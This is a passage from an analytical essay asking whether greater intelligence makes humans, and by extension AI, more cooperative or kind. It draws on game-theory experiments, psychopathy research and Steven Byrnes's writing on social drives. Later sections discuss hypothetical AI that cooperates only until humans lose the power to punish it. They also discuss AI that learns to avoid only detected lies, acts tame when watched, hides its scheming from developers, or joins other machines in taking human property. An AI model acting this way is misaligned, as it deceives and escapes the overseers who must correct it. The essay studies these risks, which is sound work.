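The lower scorers' main problem was that they were more likely than the higher scorers to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues count this as an error because it is not part of any strategy they identified in the data and it costs the player money in the long run.

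Across all players, such errors followed only about 2.5% of rounds of mutual cooperation. But one error can end the cooperation between two people. If each player has a 1% chance of lapsing in any round, about 94% of pairs will get through three more rounds without a lapse, compared with about 74% if the chance is 5%. Someone whose partner has just stopped cooperating may also be warier of the next partner, which would spread the loss of cooperation through the group.

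Proto and colleagues compare these lapses to *goal neglect*, in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it. In a task devised by the psychologist John Duncan and colleagues, people read out letters from one side of a screen until a minus sign tells them to switch sides. People with lower intelligence scores more often keep reading from the same side. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player might understand that cooperating earns more overall and still take the two extra points.

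If this is right, intelligence should matter less in games where breaking an agreement brings no immediate gain. Proto and colleagues tested this with the *stag hunt*, in which two players earn 48 points each if both choose stag, while a player who chooses hare gets 25 whatever the other does. Once both are choosing stag, a player who switches to hare loses points immediately. Both groups soon settled on stag and kept choosing it.

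Intelligence also made no significant difference to earnings in the *battle of the sexes*. In this game, one agreement pays the first player 48 and the second 25, another reverses the payoffs, and failing to agree pays nothing. The fair solution is to take turns. Higher scorers were better at finding it, but once a pair had started taking turns, both groups rarely broke the pattern. When the experimenters changed the payoffs so that a player could gain four points by abandoning a fair compromise, the higher scorers again kept to the compromise more often.

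A common cause that made people both smarter and nicer would not easily explain this pattern. One that improved self-control might, since taking two points now and losing many later is a failure of self-control as much as of reasoning. The results for conscientiousness, which includes self-discipline, count somewhat against that explanation. Groups with high conscientiousness cooperated less, apparently because cautious people didn't want to risk getting only 12 points. Still, nobody in these experiments raised anyone's intelligence, so a common cause that improves both test scores and resistance to small temptations could explain the results.

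The higher scorers also stopped cooperating when it became less attractive. With a 50% chance of another round, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one session of high scorers where it rose. That chance was still well above the 8% minimum, so cooperation could have been profitable. But players now needed to expect at least 38% of their partners to cooperate, and many evidently didn't. Sofianos, Rustichini and Proto write in *How clever people help societies work together better*, an article for a general audience, that intelligent people "are not inherently more cooperative".

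### Cooperation when nobody can repay it

If intelligence affects cooperation by helping people see what is in their own interest, more intelligent people should cooperate less in a prisoner's dilemma with only one round. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* (2013) reports this result. The paper's explanation is that intelligent people more easily grasp how unusual it is to have an anonymous partner whom they will never meet again. This is only one experiment, and studies of dictator and public goods games, where giving also leaves the giver worse off, disagree on whether more intelligent people give more or less.

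Researchers have also tested whether people cooperate less when they stop to think. David Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) combined 67 studies, with 17,647 participants, in which experimenters had pushed people towards intuition or deliberation, for example by making them hurry. Rand theorised that intuition favours whatever usually works in daily life, where people tend to meet again, and that deliberation lets them notice when a situation is different. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, also titled *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, 51 of the studies looked at cooperation that could not benefit the person cooperating, and 16 at cooperation that could.

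The results fitted the theory. People who relied on intuition cooperated 17.3% more when cooperating did not benefit them, and there was no significant difference when it could. But the first result weakened when other researchers added 36 new experiments, with the effect falling from about six percentage points to about two. When they left out six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion instead of reason, it fell to one point, which could be due to chance. People told to follow their emotions may simply take that as a hint that they ought to be generous.

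So deliberation probably has little effect on unrewarded cooperation in either direction. That is less damaging to the optimist than Rand's original result, but it doesn't support the idea that thinking harder makes people kinder. These studies are also only indirect evidence about intelligence, because making someone think for longer is different from making them more intelligent.

One result suggests that more intelligent people reciprocate even when they gain nothing by it. Proto and colleagues describe a trust game that Burks and colleagues reported in 2009, in which one player sends money to another, who can send some back. A selfish second player would keep everything, because the game ends there. More intelligent players sent more when they moved first. When they moved second, they returned more to those who had been generous and less to those who had sent little. It looks as though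 these players had a sense of fairness and applied it more consistently, which an explanation of the human pattern based purely on self-interest leaves out.

### Playing with someone less able

The first experiments grouped people of similar ability, but a very intelligent machine would deal with partners much less able than itself. Proto and colleagues also ran sessions that mixed higher and lower scorers, with encouraging results. The higher scorers cooperated more throughout, the lower scorers cooperated more as the session went on, and by the end both earned similar amounts. The higher scorers do not seem to have exploited the others, although nobody knew anyone else's score. They may even have taught the lower scorers to cooperate, by reliably punishing defection and returning cooperation.

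Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested what happens when people know roughly how intelligent their partner is. They had 100 people play the same repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs and 75% chance of another round. In half the sessions, each player saw a line with a circle marking their own score and a short band showing roughly where their partner's score lay.

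This information reduced the odds that a player would open with cooperation by about 74%, lowering the probability by about 12 percentage points. The drop was clearest among players who saw that they had the higher score, and it grew with the gap in scores. The evidence that lower scorers also became less cooperative was weak, and by some measures they became more trusting. They were about two points worse off in the first round of each game.

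Lambrecht and colleagues think the higher scorers trusted their partners less. Such distrust is reasonable if less able players do lapse more often, since a partner's lapse leaves a cooperator with 12 points. A 2021 draft of the paper instead describes the higher scorers as trying to earn more by defecting against people they expected to keep cooperating. Both motives would produce the same first move, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. According to the draft, the higher scorers eventually learned that defecting did not earn them more and went back to cooperating about as much as players who had no information.

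One would expect that recovery from self-interested players whose partners can still retaliate. The scores changed what players believed about each other, but each player could still cut the other's earnings from 48 points to 25. Lambrecht and colleagues therefore tested unequal intelligence among players with equal power. If the lower scorers had been unable to retaliate, the higher scorers would have had no retaliation to learn from.

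The same paper also reports that in the battle of the sexes, higher scorers who knew their position insisted more often on the agreement that favoured them. When the experimenters lowered the smaller payoff from 25 to 12, so that giving way meant losing more, this no longer happened. The draft reports that the lower scorers then got their preferred outcome more often. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the less able players were less willing to give in when more was at stake. Refusing to give in works in this game because both players get nothing without an agreement, so it would not work against someone who could do well alone.

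### Good conduct without benevolence

The calculation that favours cooperation leaves out the partner's points, so a player who would happily see the partner get nothing still compares 192 with 125 and cooperates. Such calculation can therefore make people behave reliably well without any benevolence, much as concern for his reputation does with Kant's shopkeeper.

In Model A, more intelligence never makes an agent with a care weight of zero more helpful. But in the repeated game, such an agent will still help people who can reward it, and a more intelligent one may do so more consistently. For example, a paperclip maximiser would keep its promises to a steel supplier it needed.

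This explanation fits the human evidence on crime fairly well, because courts and employers punish offenders. It fits the evidence on voting badly, because one vote almost never changes a national result and few people would know or mind if a particular Swede didn't vote. So some of what intelligent people do for others must have another cause.

The explanation also makes a fairly precise prediction. An artificial agent should cooperate while others can reward or punish it, and the effect should weaken as its advantage over them grows. Fox's argument about the power to monitor, punish and reward leads to the same conclusion. The formula for cooperation shows how it would happen. A player who defects falls from 48 points a round to 25, because the partner stops cooperating. As a machine becomes better at managing without its partners, this fall gets smaller:

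| Machine's points per round after cooperation ends | Chance of another round needed for cooperation to pay |
|---|---|
| 25 | 8% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 46 | 50% |
| 47 | 67% |
| 48 or more | no uncertain chance is enough |

The machine's goals are the same in every row, and so is its intelligence in the formula. Only its need for people changes. Greater intelligence would probably reduce that need, so it could make a machine more cooperative at first and less cooperative later.

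A world with many machines of similar ability might preserve the balance of power. Each machine would still be vulnerable to the others, and so would have a reason to keep its agreements with them. Whether this protected humans would depend on whether the machines also punished each other for cheating humans. They might, if each thought that a rule allowing the strong to rob the weak could one day be applied to itself. Or they might agree to divide human property among themselves. Repeated games usually have many stable outcomes, as Proto and colleagues point out, and the theory doesn't guarantee that a group will settle on one that is good for outsiders.

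### Gains from trade with the less able

Hall uses comparative advantage to explain how parties of unequal ability can both gain from trade. In his example, the abler party could make two widgets in the time it spends on one gadget, while its neighbour could make only one in the time it spends on a gadget. If the neighbour trades a gadget for one and a half widgets, both end up half a widget better off.

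But the neighbour can supply only one gadget an hour. The abler party therefore gains half a widget an hour, which is about 6% of the eight it could make by itself. If it became a thousand times more productive at both tasks, it could make 8,000 widgets an hour but would still gain only half a widget an hour from trading. Even a slight nuisance, such as explaining the order or checking the gadget for defects, could outweigh that gain.

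The neighbour's tools, land and electricity, however, become more valuable to the abler party as its ability grows. If having them would increase its output by a tenth, taking them would bring in an extra 0.8 widgets an hour at the start and 800 later. At the start, the risk of a fight could easily outweigh what the abler party would gain by taking them instead of trading. Later, the fight would have to be very damaging to outweigh that gain.

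Trade may not support the neighbour even if the abler party never steals anything. Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trading, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. If the abler party can pay more for land, the neighbour's rent may rise above one and a half widgets an hour. Horses could still pull carts after tractors and lorries arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of feeding them, and farmers kept far fewer.

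Hall's argument is much stronger for machines that still depend on the human economy. A machine that needs people to run power stations, make chips and repair its hardware would lose most of its income by turning on them, rather than half a widget an hour. Comparative advantage is then a good reason to expect cooperation while the dependence lasts, but it can't be used to predict how long that will be, which depends on robots and supply chains.

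### Agents with long futures

Hall's other answer is that an AI with no fixed lifespan has more future to lose. In the repeated game, a longer future means a higher chance of another round, which can prevent defection. If that chance is 75%, a player should defect when a single defection is worth more than 117 points. At 99%, the threshold rises to 2,325 points.

A long future can also deter defection when partners rarely notice it. Suppose that partners notice a defection either at once or never. With a 75% chance of another round, a noticed defection loses the defector an average of 69 points in later rounds, so the two extra points are not worth the risk if partners notice at least 3% of defections. With a 99% chance, noticing one in a thousand is enough. So Hall is right that patience can keep an agent honest even when it is very good at hiding what it does.

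All of this assumes that the agent earns less after cooperation ends. A longer future multiplies that loss, but has no effect if the loss is zero. If a machine could earn 60 points a round by taking what it wanted, instead of 48 by cooperating, a longer future would make defection more tempting. Defecting would gain it 38 points over an expected four rounds and 1,190 over an expected hundred.

A machine might also foresee that people will lose the power to punish it. It would then be like a player in a repeated game who knows which round is the last, except that its partners might not know. Until people lost that power, it could have every reason to cooperate with them, and the more intelligent it was, the fewer lapses it would make. People could therefore learn very little from its good record about what it would do afterwards.

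## Asking whether the pattern depends on shared human motives

Self-interest does not explain well why more intelligent Swedes vote more often, or why more intelligent players in a one-off trust game return more money to a generous partner. These people seem to care about something besides what they will get back. Perhaps nearly everyone cares about fairness, other people's suffering and what others would think of them, and intelligence helps people act on these motives but does not create them.

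### How intelligence could serve motives people already have

Nearly all people feel sympathy when someone close to them suffers, and guilt when they have caused it. They grow attached to family and friends and want others to approve of them. But they also feel anger, greed and laziness, so they don't always act on their kind motives.

In a review of research on helping, Chakroff and Young (2014) point out that a person has to notice an opportunity to help and also want to take it. Intelligence could make the noticing easier. For example, a man about to drive home after four drinks might be horrified to injure a child, but no child is in front of him, so his sympathy has nothing to respond to unless he pictures the accident. A more intelligent man is more likely to picture it, and he may notice that he would condemn anyone else for driving in that state. If he also has more self-control,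 he is more likely to wait for a taxi when he is tired. None of this gives him a new motive. If he didn't mind injuring children, picturing the accident would only make him think about being arrested.

Intelligence should serve greed and spite as well as kindness. An embezzler needs foresight and self-control too. So if smarter people behave better on balance, something must make intelligence help kind motives more than unkind ones.

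Distance may be part of the answer. Anger usually has a target close at hand, whereas Chakroff and Young suggest that people give little to strangers overseas partly because it is hard to empathise with people they never see. Imagination should therefore matter more for sympathy than for anger. Stewart-Williams's point about crime may also be part of the answer, since clever people can often satisfy their greed with a well-paid job, without turning to crime.

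### Why nearly everyone should have the same basic motives

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in 1990 that complex inborn machinery must be nearly universal within a species. Such machinery depends on many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. Suppose a piece of mental machinery needs 20 genes, and 90% of people have the right version of each. Only about 12% of people would have all 20, because 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. Most of their children would not inherit the full set, so natural selection would have little effect on the machinery. If instead 99.9% of people had the right version of each gene, about 98% would have all 20. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if each gene it depends on becomes very common.

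If sympathy depends on machinery like this, nearly everyone has it for the same reason that nearly everyone has working kidneys. But people could still differ greatly in how strongly they feel it, just as they differ greatly in height even though everyone has the machinery for growing.

A simple switch can also turn complex machinery on or off. A single gene on the Y chromosome usually starts an embryo developing as a male, although both sexes carry most of the genes for building either body. Something similar could in principle leave a few people without sympathy. But the argument rules out a minority with a completely different conscience, as intricate as the usual one and built from different genes.

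The argument also doesn't show which motives are inborn. Children could learn guilt from their parents, in which case its universality would depend on how people bring up children. And the argument doesn't apply to machines, because engineers don't shuffle the designs of two AIs to produce a third. They could build one machine with motives that no other machine shares.

Even a motive that all humans share may extend to only a few people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, describes a hypothetical case in the comments on one of his posts. Alice, a retired hospice nurse, is alone with her dying daughter in a snowbound house, and nobody will ever know what she does. Byrnes predicts that more than 90% of Alices would try to make the daughter feel comfortable and loved, rather than do the dishes or hurt her out of curiosity. The commenter he is answering agrees that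 parents love their children, but replies that many people decline to look after their own parents and that history is full of cruelty for convenience or fun. Both could be right, since most people care deeply about someone but many care very little about everyone else.

### Sympathy, approval and their unkind counterparts

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes tries to work out how social motives operate in the brain. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts out more or less blank and acquires knowledge and skills. The steering part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules specified by genes and sends out rewards and punishments, such as pleasure at eating when hungry. People come to want whatever reliably brings reward. On this picture, differences in intelligence would lie mostly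 in the learning part, while the basic motives come from the steering part.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes proposes that one circuit produces four kinds of social reward. Which one a person feels depends on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy and whether the other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person's attention is elsewhere | The other person is thinking about you |
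|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Half of the entries in this table are unkind, and even sympathy doesn't always lead people to help. Watching a friend suffer is unpleasant, and helping is only one way to stop the feeling. You can also look away, decide that the friend deserves it, or persuade yourself that things aren't so bad. Intelligent people may well be better at inventing such excuses.

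The desire for approval may explain some of the good behaviour that nobody sees. *Social drives 2* suggests that people get a small reward from imagining how they look to those they admire, and that they may do this 10,000 times a day, though the number is a guess. The idea fits voting, since a man alone in a polling booth can still picture his friends approving. Knowing that no one will find out doesn't remove the feeling at once. Byrnes compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which can make you anxious even if you are certain the spider can't escape.

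The same post may contain the best answer to why intelligence favours kind motives over unkind ones. Byrnes argues that thinking about yourself tends to bring to mind how others see you, so people come to regard the desires their friends admire as their real ones, and the rest as lapses. Someone whose friends admire long walks will feel he has given in to a weakness if he stays in bed with a book, though he might feel that way about the walk if they admired reading instead. People use their willpower to act on the desires they endorse, so if most communities admire generosity more than theft, self-control will mostly serve generosity.

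But in a gang that admires violence, self-control would help members commit it. The explanation therefore predicts that the link between intelligence and good conduct will weaken or even reverse where people admire cruelty. The best evidence for the link, from Swedish and Finnish registers, can't test this prediction because both countries are peaceful and their people mostly admire law-abiding behaviour.

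Much of Byrnes's theory is speculative. He says that, to his knowledge, scientists have not yet identified the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. But the broader explanation requires only that nearly everyone has some such motives and that these motives don't come from intelligence, so it doesn't depend on his circuit.

### Clever people without the usual motives

Psychopathy separates motives from intelligence, so studying it can test whether intelligence produces concern for others. If so, clever people should very rarely be callous. If intelligence only serves motives that come from elsewhere, callous people should be about as clever as everyone else but behave worse.

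Byrnes has a theory of why someone might lack the social motives but have most others. He thinks bodily arousal, such as a quickened pulse, multiplies the strength of sympathy and approval but not of most other drives, such as hunger. People with very low arousal would then feel hunger normally but hardly feel other people's pain.

A person may also have some of these motives without the others. One woman commenting on *Social drives 2* says she has almost no guilt or concern for others but a very strong wish to be liked, and that she has learned to act kindly fairly reliably. This is one self-report, but it suggests that a wish for approval can partly replace sympathy as a motive for kindness, at least while there are people whose approval matters.

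According to *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*, Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist who developed the first formal criteria for psychopathy, described the psychopath as usually cleverer than the average person, but Hare and Neumann later concluded that there was little reason to believe this. Pooled data support Hare and Neumann's conclusion. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) combined 105 correlations from 27,094 people and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. The later review of 143 studies found almost the same figure.

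A correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy is weak. If psychopathy scores follow a bell curve and the top 1% count as highly psychopathic, about 0.7% of people with an IQ of 130 would still be in that group. A very high IQ is therefore only weak evidence that someone has a conscience.

Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues found slightly stronger correlations for two diagnoses that depend more on what people do: −0.13 for antisocial personality disorder and −0.11 for conduct disorder in young people. One would expect this if intelligence affects behaviour more than it affects concern for others, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence.

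*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle and colleagues, 2013) tested two opposite hypotheses across 48 samples. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that highly intelligent people tend to exploit others. The other is that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for what they lack. The review found support for neither.

Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs online psychology studies, found a correlation of −0.24 between IQ and sadism among 701 people. Sadism is clearly a motive, so if this result held up in larger samples, it would weaken the claim that intelligence doesn't affect motives. But the sample may be unusual, because it also showed a correlation of −0.20 between IQ and narcissism, while the large reviews find roughly zero.

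Callousness is much more closely related to bad conduct than intelligence is to callousness. *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.30 between the two across 47,622 people. Squaring the correlations, psychopathy goes with about 9% of the variation in sexual aggression, while intelligence goes with about 0.5% of the variation in psychopathy. Some of the 0.30 may be circular, because many psychopathy tests count past offences, but the gap between 9% and 0.5% is large. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, also found more misconduct at work among people with these traits.

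### Whether intelligence restrains callous people

A more direct test would compare how intelligence affects conduct in callous people and in everyone else. If intelligence improves conduct by helping people act on kind motives, it should do little to improve the conduct of people who barely have such motives, and it might even help them do harm.

González Moraga, Garcia and colleagues (2019) observe in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* that researchers have largely neglected whether intelligence changes the link between psychopathy and aggression. One reason may be that testing this requires many participants. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and offending is −0.20 in ordinary people and zero in callous people. Researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.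 Few prisons or clinics can supply that many highly psychopathic people, and smaller studies could easily contradict each other by chance.

The results would also be hard to interpret, because even people with no sympathy for others want to avoid prison. If intelligent psychopaths commit fewer recorded crimes than less intelligent ones, they may be choosing safer ways to exploit people, or avoiding conviction. The opposite result would be more informative, because it would mean that intelligence was helping callous people do more harm despite giving them better reasons to be careful.

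Researchers could learn more by measuring harm that is unlikely to be punished, such as draining a lonely relative's savings through technically voluntary gifts. The shared-motives explanation predicts that greater intelligence will not reduce this sort of harm among callous people. The self-interest explanation predicts much the same for people who have nothing to fear from their victims, so researchers need to compare callous people with ordinary people. If the shared-motives explanation is right, greater intelligence should make ordinary people less likely to do even the harm that nobody would punish.

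### Whether reasoning can widen concern by itself

The philosopher Peter Singer gave a reason to doubt that intelligence merely serves existing motives. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he argued that human altruism began with relatives and with neighbours who could return a favour, and that reasoning then extended it to others. People who live together have to justify their conduct to each other with reasons that others could accept, and "because it's good for me" persuades nobody else. It is then hard to explain why those reasons should apply only to their own tribe, or only to humans and not to other animals that suffer.

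Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, which can take people further than they meant to go. If he is right, intelligence can change what people care about, and a machine that reasoned better than any human might go as far as reasoning can take it.

Some people do seem to change this way. Someone who loves dogs may read about pig farming, fail to find a relevant difference between dogs and pigs, and give up bacon. It would be strange to say that he always cared about pigs and has only become more effective at helping them.

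But he started by loving dogs, just as Singer's own account starts with concern for relatives and neighbours. The argument needs some such starting point, because an agent that cares about nobody can consistently treat dogs, pigs and people with equal indifference. An agent that cares only about itself can also be consistent. It can accept that your pain matters to you exactly as its own matters to it, and still see no reason to prevent yours.

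Consistency doesn't even determine how a caring person should resolve a contradiction. The dog lover could do it by caring less about dogs. Most people find that repugnant, and Byrnes's account of moral reasoning suggests why. He thinks that when people consider a principle such as preventing the suffering of any sentient being, they notice whether it feels appealing, and that the appeal comes largely from sympathy. On this view, the dog lover may recognize through logic that he has a choice to make, but his sympathy strongly influences what he chooses.

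Singer's point about justification is harder to apply to a powerful machine. People need reasons that others can accept because they need others' cooperation. A machine that didn't need anyone's agreement could act without justifying itself, or it could write excellent justifications without believing them.

Singer's argument gives good reason to expect intelligence to extend concern that already exists, which makes the shared-motives explanation somewhat more hopeful. A machine with a little real concern for people might come to care about more of them as it reflected. But the argument gives no reason to expect concern to appear in a machine that has none.

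### Byrnes's case for expecting ruthless machines

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes concludes from his view of human motives that we should expect artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be a "ruthless sociopath", an agent that lies, cheats and steals whenever doing so benefits it, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies.

Byrnes argues that a superintelligence able to run innovative companies for years, or invent whole new sciences, must have some way of finding the rare actions that succeed. He thinks only two ways work in practice. An AI can imitate skilled humans, or it can search for the actions that best achieve some objective, as programs do in reinforcement learning and planning.

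Imitation doesn't make an AI ruthless, because most of the humans it imitates are not ruthless. But Byrnes doubts that imitation can take an AI far beyond what humans already know. He imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position, with nobody to teach them, went from the Stone Age to modern industry. For AIs to do the same, he argues, they would have to choose which new ideas to keep by how well those ideas served an objective. Over the centuries, what they learned this way would outweigh what they had first learned from humans.

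A system that searches for ways to achieve an objective tends to find loopholes. A developer who punishes an AI for lying can punish only the lies they detect, so the AI may learn only to avoid getting caught. If the objective is to make someone happy, the most effective plan may be to drug them. Humans also search for ways to achieve their goals, but Byrnes argues that social drives keep most of them from being ruthless. He concludes that a superintelligence will be ruthless unless its programmers build in something that has the same effect, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that.

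Several commenters think Byrnes moves too fast in allowing only two possibilities. One thinks it more likely than not that developers can train a decent character into an AI and maintain it by continuing that training as the AI learns. This commenter notes that people interpret new experiences through values they already hold, which often reinforces those values. Byrnes replies that open-ended learning needs an outside standard, which would gradually take over, but it isn't obvious that it must. Scientists spend decades learning which experiments work, and this seldom makes them indifferent to their children. Byrnes would say that their social drives keep rewarding them for loving their children, but continued character training might do something similar for an AI.

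Another commenter makes what is probably the best objection, arguing that humans became mostly non-sociopathic because they had to look like good allies to other people, who were skilled at spotting fakes, and really caring was a reliable way to look caring. Developers could apply the same pressure to AIs, and they have advantages our ancestors lacked, since they can record everything an AI does, inspect its internal workings and rerun a situation with the details changed.

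*The Selfish Machine* gives this objection some support. It compares AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose animals for traits such as docility, and argues that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AIs when intelligent people do the choosing.

Byrnes answers that evolution selected among brains with different inborn rewards. Developers usually set the rewards themselves and then select among the behaviours a system learns. Similarly, breeding the tamest wolves changes what their descendants want, but feeding one wolf for acting tame may only teach it when to act that way. An AI clever enough to know when people are watching could act tame regardless of what it wanted. If developers found signs of scheming inside it and trained them away, they might be teaching it to hide its thoughts.

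This is a good answer given current practice. But developers could in principle try many reward designs and keep the ones that produced honest systems, which would be much closer to breeding. It would be hard to tell honest systems from ones that were just good at passing the tests.

The two sides agree more than the post's title suggests, since neither expects greater intelligence alone to keep a powerful AI from being ruthless. Byrnes thinks there is probably a way to build a powerful AI that isn't ruthless, because humans are a partial example, but he allows that it might require growing up with a human body in a human community. His critics expect developers to succeed by selecting for good character or training it in.

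### Giving machines mammalian motives

If good conduct depends on human motives, an obvious suggestion is to give machines similar motives. Darwin thought that the moral sense first arose from the parental and social instincts of mammals, as Narvaez (2014) recounts in *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality*. Sarma and Hay (2016) build on a similar idea in *Mammalian Value Systems*, where they informally divide what we call human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. The mammalian values include attachment, playfulness, anxiety and love, which humans share with many other animals.

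Sarma and Hay propose an AI that learns what people value by watching what they choose. It needs a rough guess to start from, and a better guess means fewer mistakes as it learns. In their example, a household robot works out that the family cat is nutritious but not that the family loves it. A robot that expected people to form attachments, as mammals do, would need much less evidence to leave the cat alone. Sarma and Hay imagine an AI with a mammalian core that then studies all of human literature and cinema, and gradually picks up the subtler values that culture has added.

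The proposal conflates knowing what people want with being motivated by it, and this explanation depends on the distinction. A robot can know that people love their cats without caring about either, and a confidence trickster uses that sort of knowledge to exploit people. Mammalian emotions would be a useful starting guess about what humans want. For the robot to act on that guess, its designers must also make it want humans to get what they want, or give it those emotions.

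Giving a machine mammalian emotions would cause problems too. Sarma and Hay's list also includes anger and territoriality, and male lions often kill the cubs of rivals. A more intelligent machine with all the mammalian motives might act on the harmful ones more effectively.

Byrnes has considered copying only the better human motives into a machine, by fixing the setting that distinguishes friends from enemies so that the machine treats everyone as a friend. He thinks it could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But he worries that a machine without spite might misread people who have it, because the circuit he proposes works partly by briefly simulating what the other person feels. He now leans towards including a little spite, perhaps only during training.

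### What would count against the explanation

If shared motives explain the human pattern, more intelligence makes an agent better at pursuing the aims it already has. In Model A, for example, the care weight determines whether people benefit. Greater intelligence will then improve a machine's treatment of people who can't reward or punish it only if someone has given the machine something like sympathy or a wish for approval, perhaps by training it on human writing.

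Some findings about humans would count against the view that intelligence mostly helps people live up to motives they and their friends endorse. One would be a link between intelligence and concern for others so strong that clever, callous people were very rare, but the psychopathy studies come close to ruling that out. Another would be evidence that intelligence reduced cruelty as much in communities that admired cruelty as in those that didn't.

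Beren Millidge raises a different challenge in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), arguing that concern for others is a by-product of learning. A brain can't try out every situation, so it learns to estimate how rewarding a new one will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. Being hugged and seeing someone else hugged have a lot in common, and the brain may represent them in similar ways. Some of the pleasure of being hugged could then carry over to seeing someone else hugged, even in an animal whose inborn rewards were entirely selfish. If so, a machine that learned in the same way might start to care about others without anyone designing it to.

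Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*. Tofu and feta look alike, he points out, but someone who likes tofu won't keep liking feta if it tastes horrible to them. Similarly, a hungry person soon learns that watching a friend eat doesn't fill his own stomach. The brain is good at learning which resemblances matter for reward, so selfish rewards should gradually remove the empathy unless some special mechanism protects it.

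Psychopathy fits Byrnes's side of this argument somewhat better, since psychopaths can evidently learn and reason about as well as other people while feeling little empathy for them. But their brains might differ in some way that suppresses an empathy they would otherwise have. Millidge himself says that evolution often reduces natural empathy, for example towards rivals, so even if he is right, a machine's empathy might not survive the rest of its training.

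The clearest test would use a machine that had never learned from humans. Byrnes says he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model from scratch by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, without first training it on human text, and the result wasn't psychopathic. It would be even stronger evidence against the shared-motives explanation if a series of such machines, each more capable than the last, made greater and greater efforts to help people who could do nothing for them.

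## Asking whether intelligence and empathy evolved together

Evolution produced both human intelligence and the motives that nearly all people share. Some researchers think that both evolved because human ancestors lived in groups. If so, an optimist could argue that intelligence and concern for others tend to develop together, and that a very intelligent machine would become kind for much the same reason that human ancestors did. This argument holds only if group life made those ancestors kinder as well as more intelligent, and if something similar happens to machines.

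### Why living in groups might favour a large brain

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its oxygen. Natural selection should shrink an organ that uses so much energy unless it helps its owner survive or reproduce. In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) asked what apes needed their intelligence for. Apes can solve hard reasoning problems in a laboratory, but the wild gorillas he watched for two months seemed to do little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but a young chimpanzee can learn this by trial and error or by copying its elders, rather than by reasoning.

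Humphrey argued that the hardest problems in an ape's life come from dealing with other apes. He thought Robinson Crusoe's island became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived. An animal in a group has to predict companions who are also predicting it and changing their plans in response. Humphrey proposed that "the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together". But he also thought each animal gains by outmanoeuvring the others. If the best schemers have the most offspring, every generation faces cleverer rivals than the last, and intelligence keeps rising.

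In the 1990s Robin Dunbar tested the idea by comparing species. He found that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex (a part of the brain involved in learning and reasoning) relative to the rest of the brain. Extending the pattern to humans, he estimated a natural group size of about 150. His claim that group life selected for large brains became known as the *social brain hypothesis*. In *The social brain hypothesis*, Dunbar (2024) counts more than 50 published analyses, all but five of which found that brain size predicts group size. These analyses are not all independent, because the number of primate species to compare is limited.

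### Whether fruit explains brain size better

The best-known challenge is *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017), which used a much larger sample of primates than earlier studies and allowed for body size and how closely the species are related. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while several measures of social life made no difference. Finding and opening fruit may take more thought, because it grows in scattered places at different times and often has a tough skin. Fruit also provides more energy than leaves, which could help to feed a large brain.

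In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien describes two earlier studies that led her to the question. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other found them in species where several males and several females live and mate together. Both results were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis. A hypothesis that can accommodate either result is hard to test, because researchers can decide afterwards which kind of social life counts as complex.

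Dunbar replies that his critics ask what limits brain size, which he thinks is obviously food, whereas he asks what limits group size. He cites four analyses designed to trace causal paths, all of which suggest that larger groups selected for larger brains, which then required a better diet. More recently, in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) linked brain growth to reliance on large groups for protection against predators, but found that much growth was possible only in species that also ate more fruit.

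Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, also found a role for both diet and sociality. Across 128 species, body size alone explained about 80% of the variation in brain size. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of what remained. The social measure that mattered was mating system. Group size had a slightly negative effect: doubling it would shrink the brain by 2.7% over the 73 million years of the primate family tree. This counts against the idea that having more companions made primates clever.

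Social life might also improve social skills without improving intelligence in general. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social task but not on the nonsocial one.

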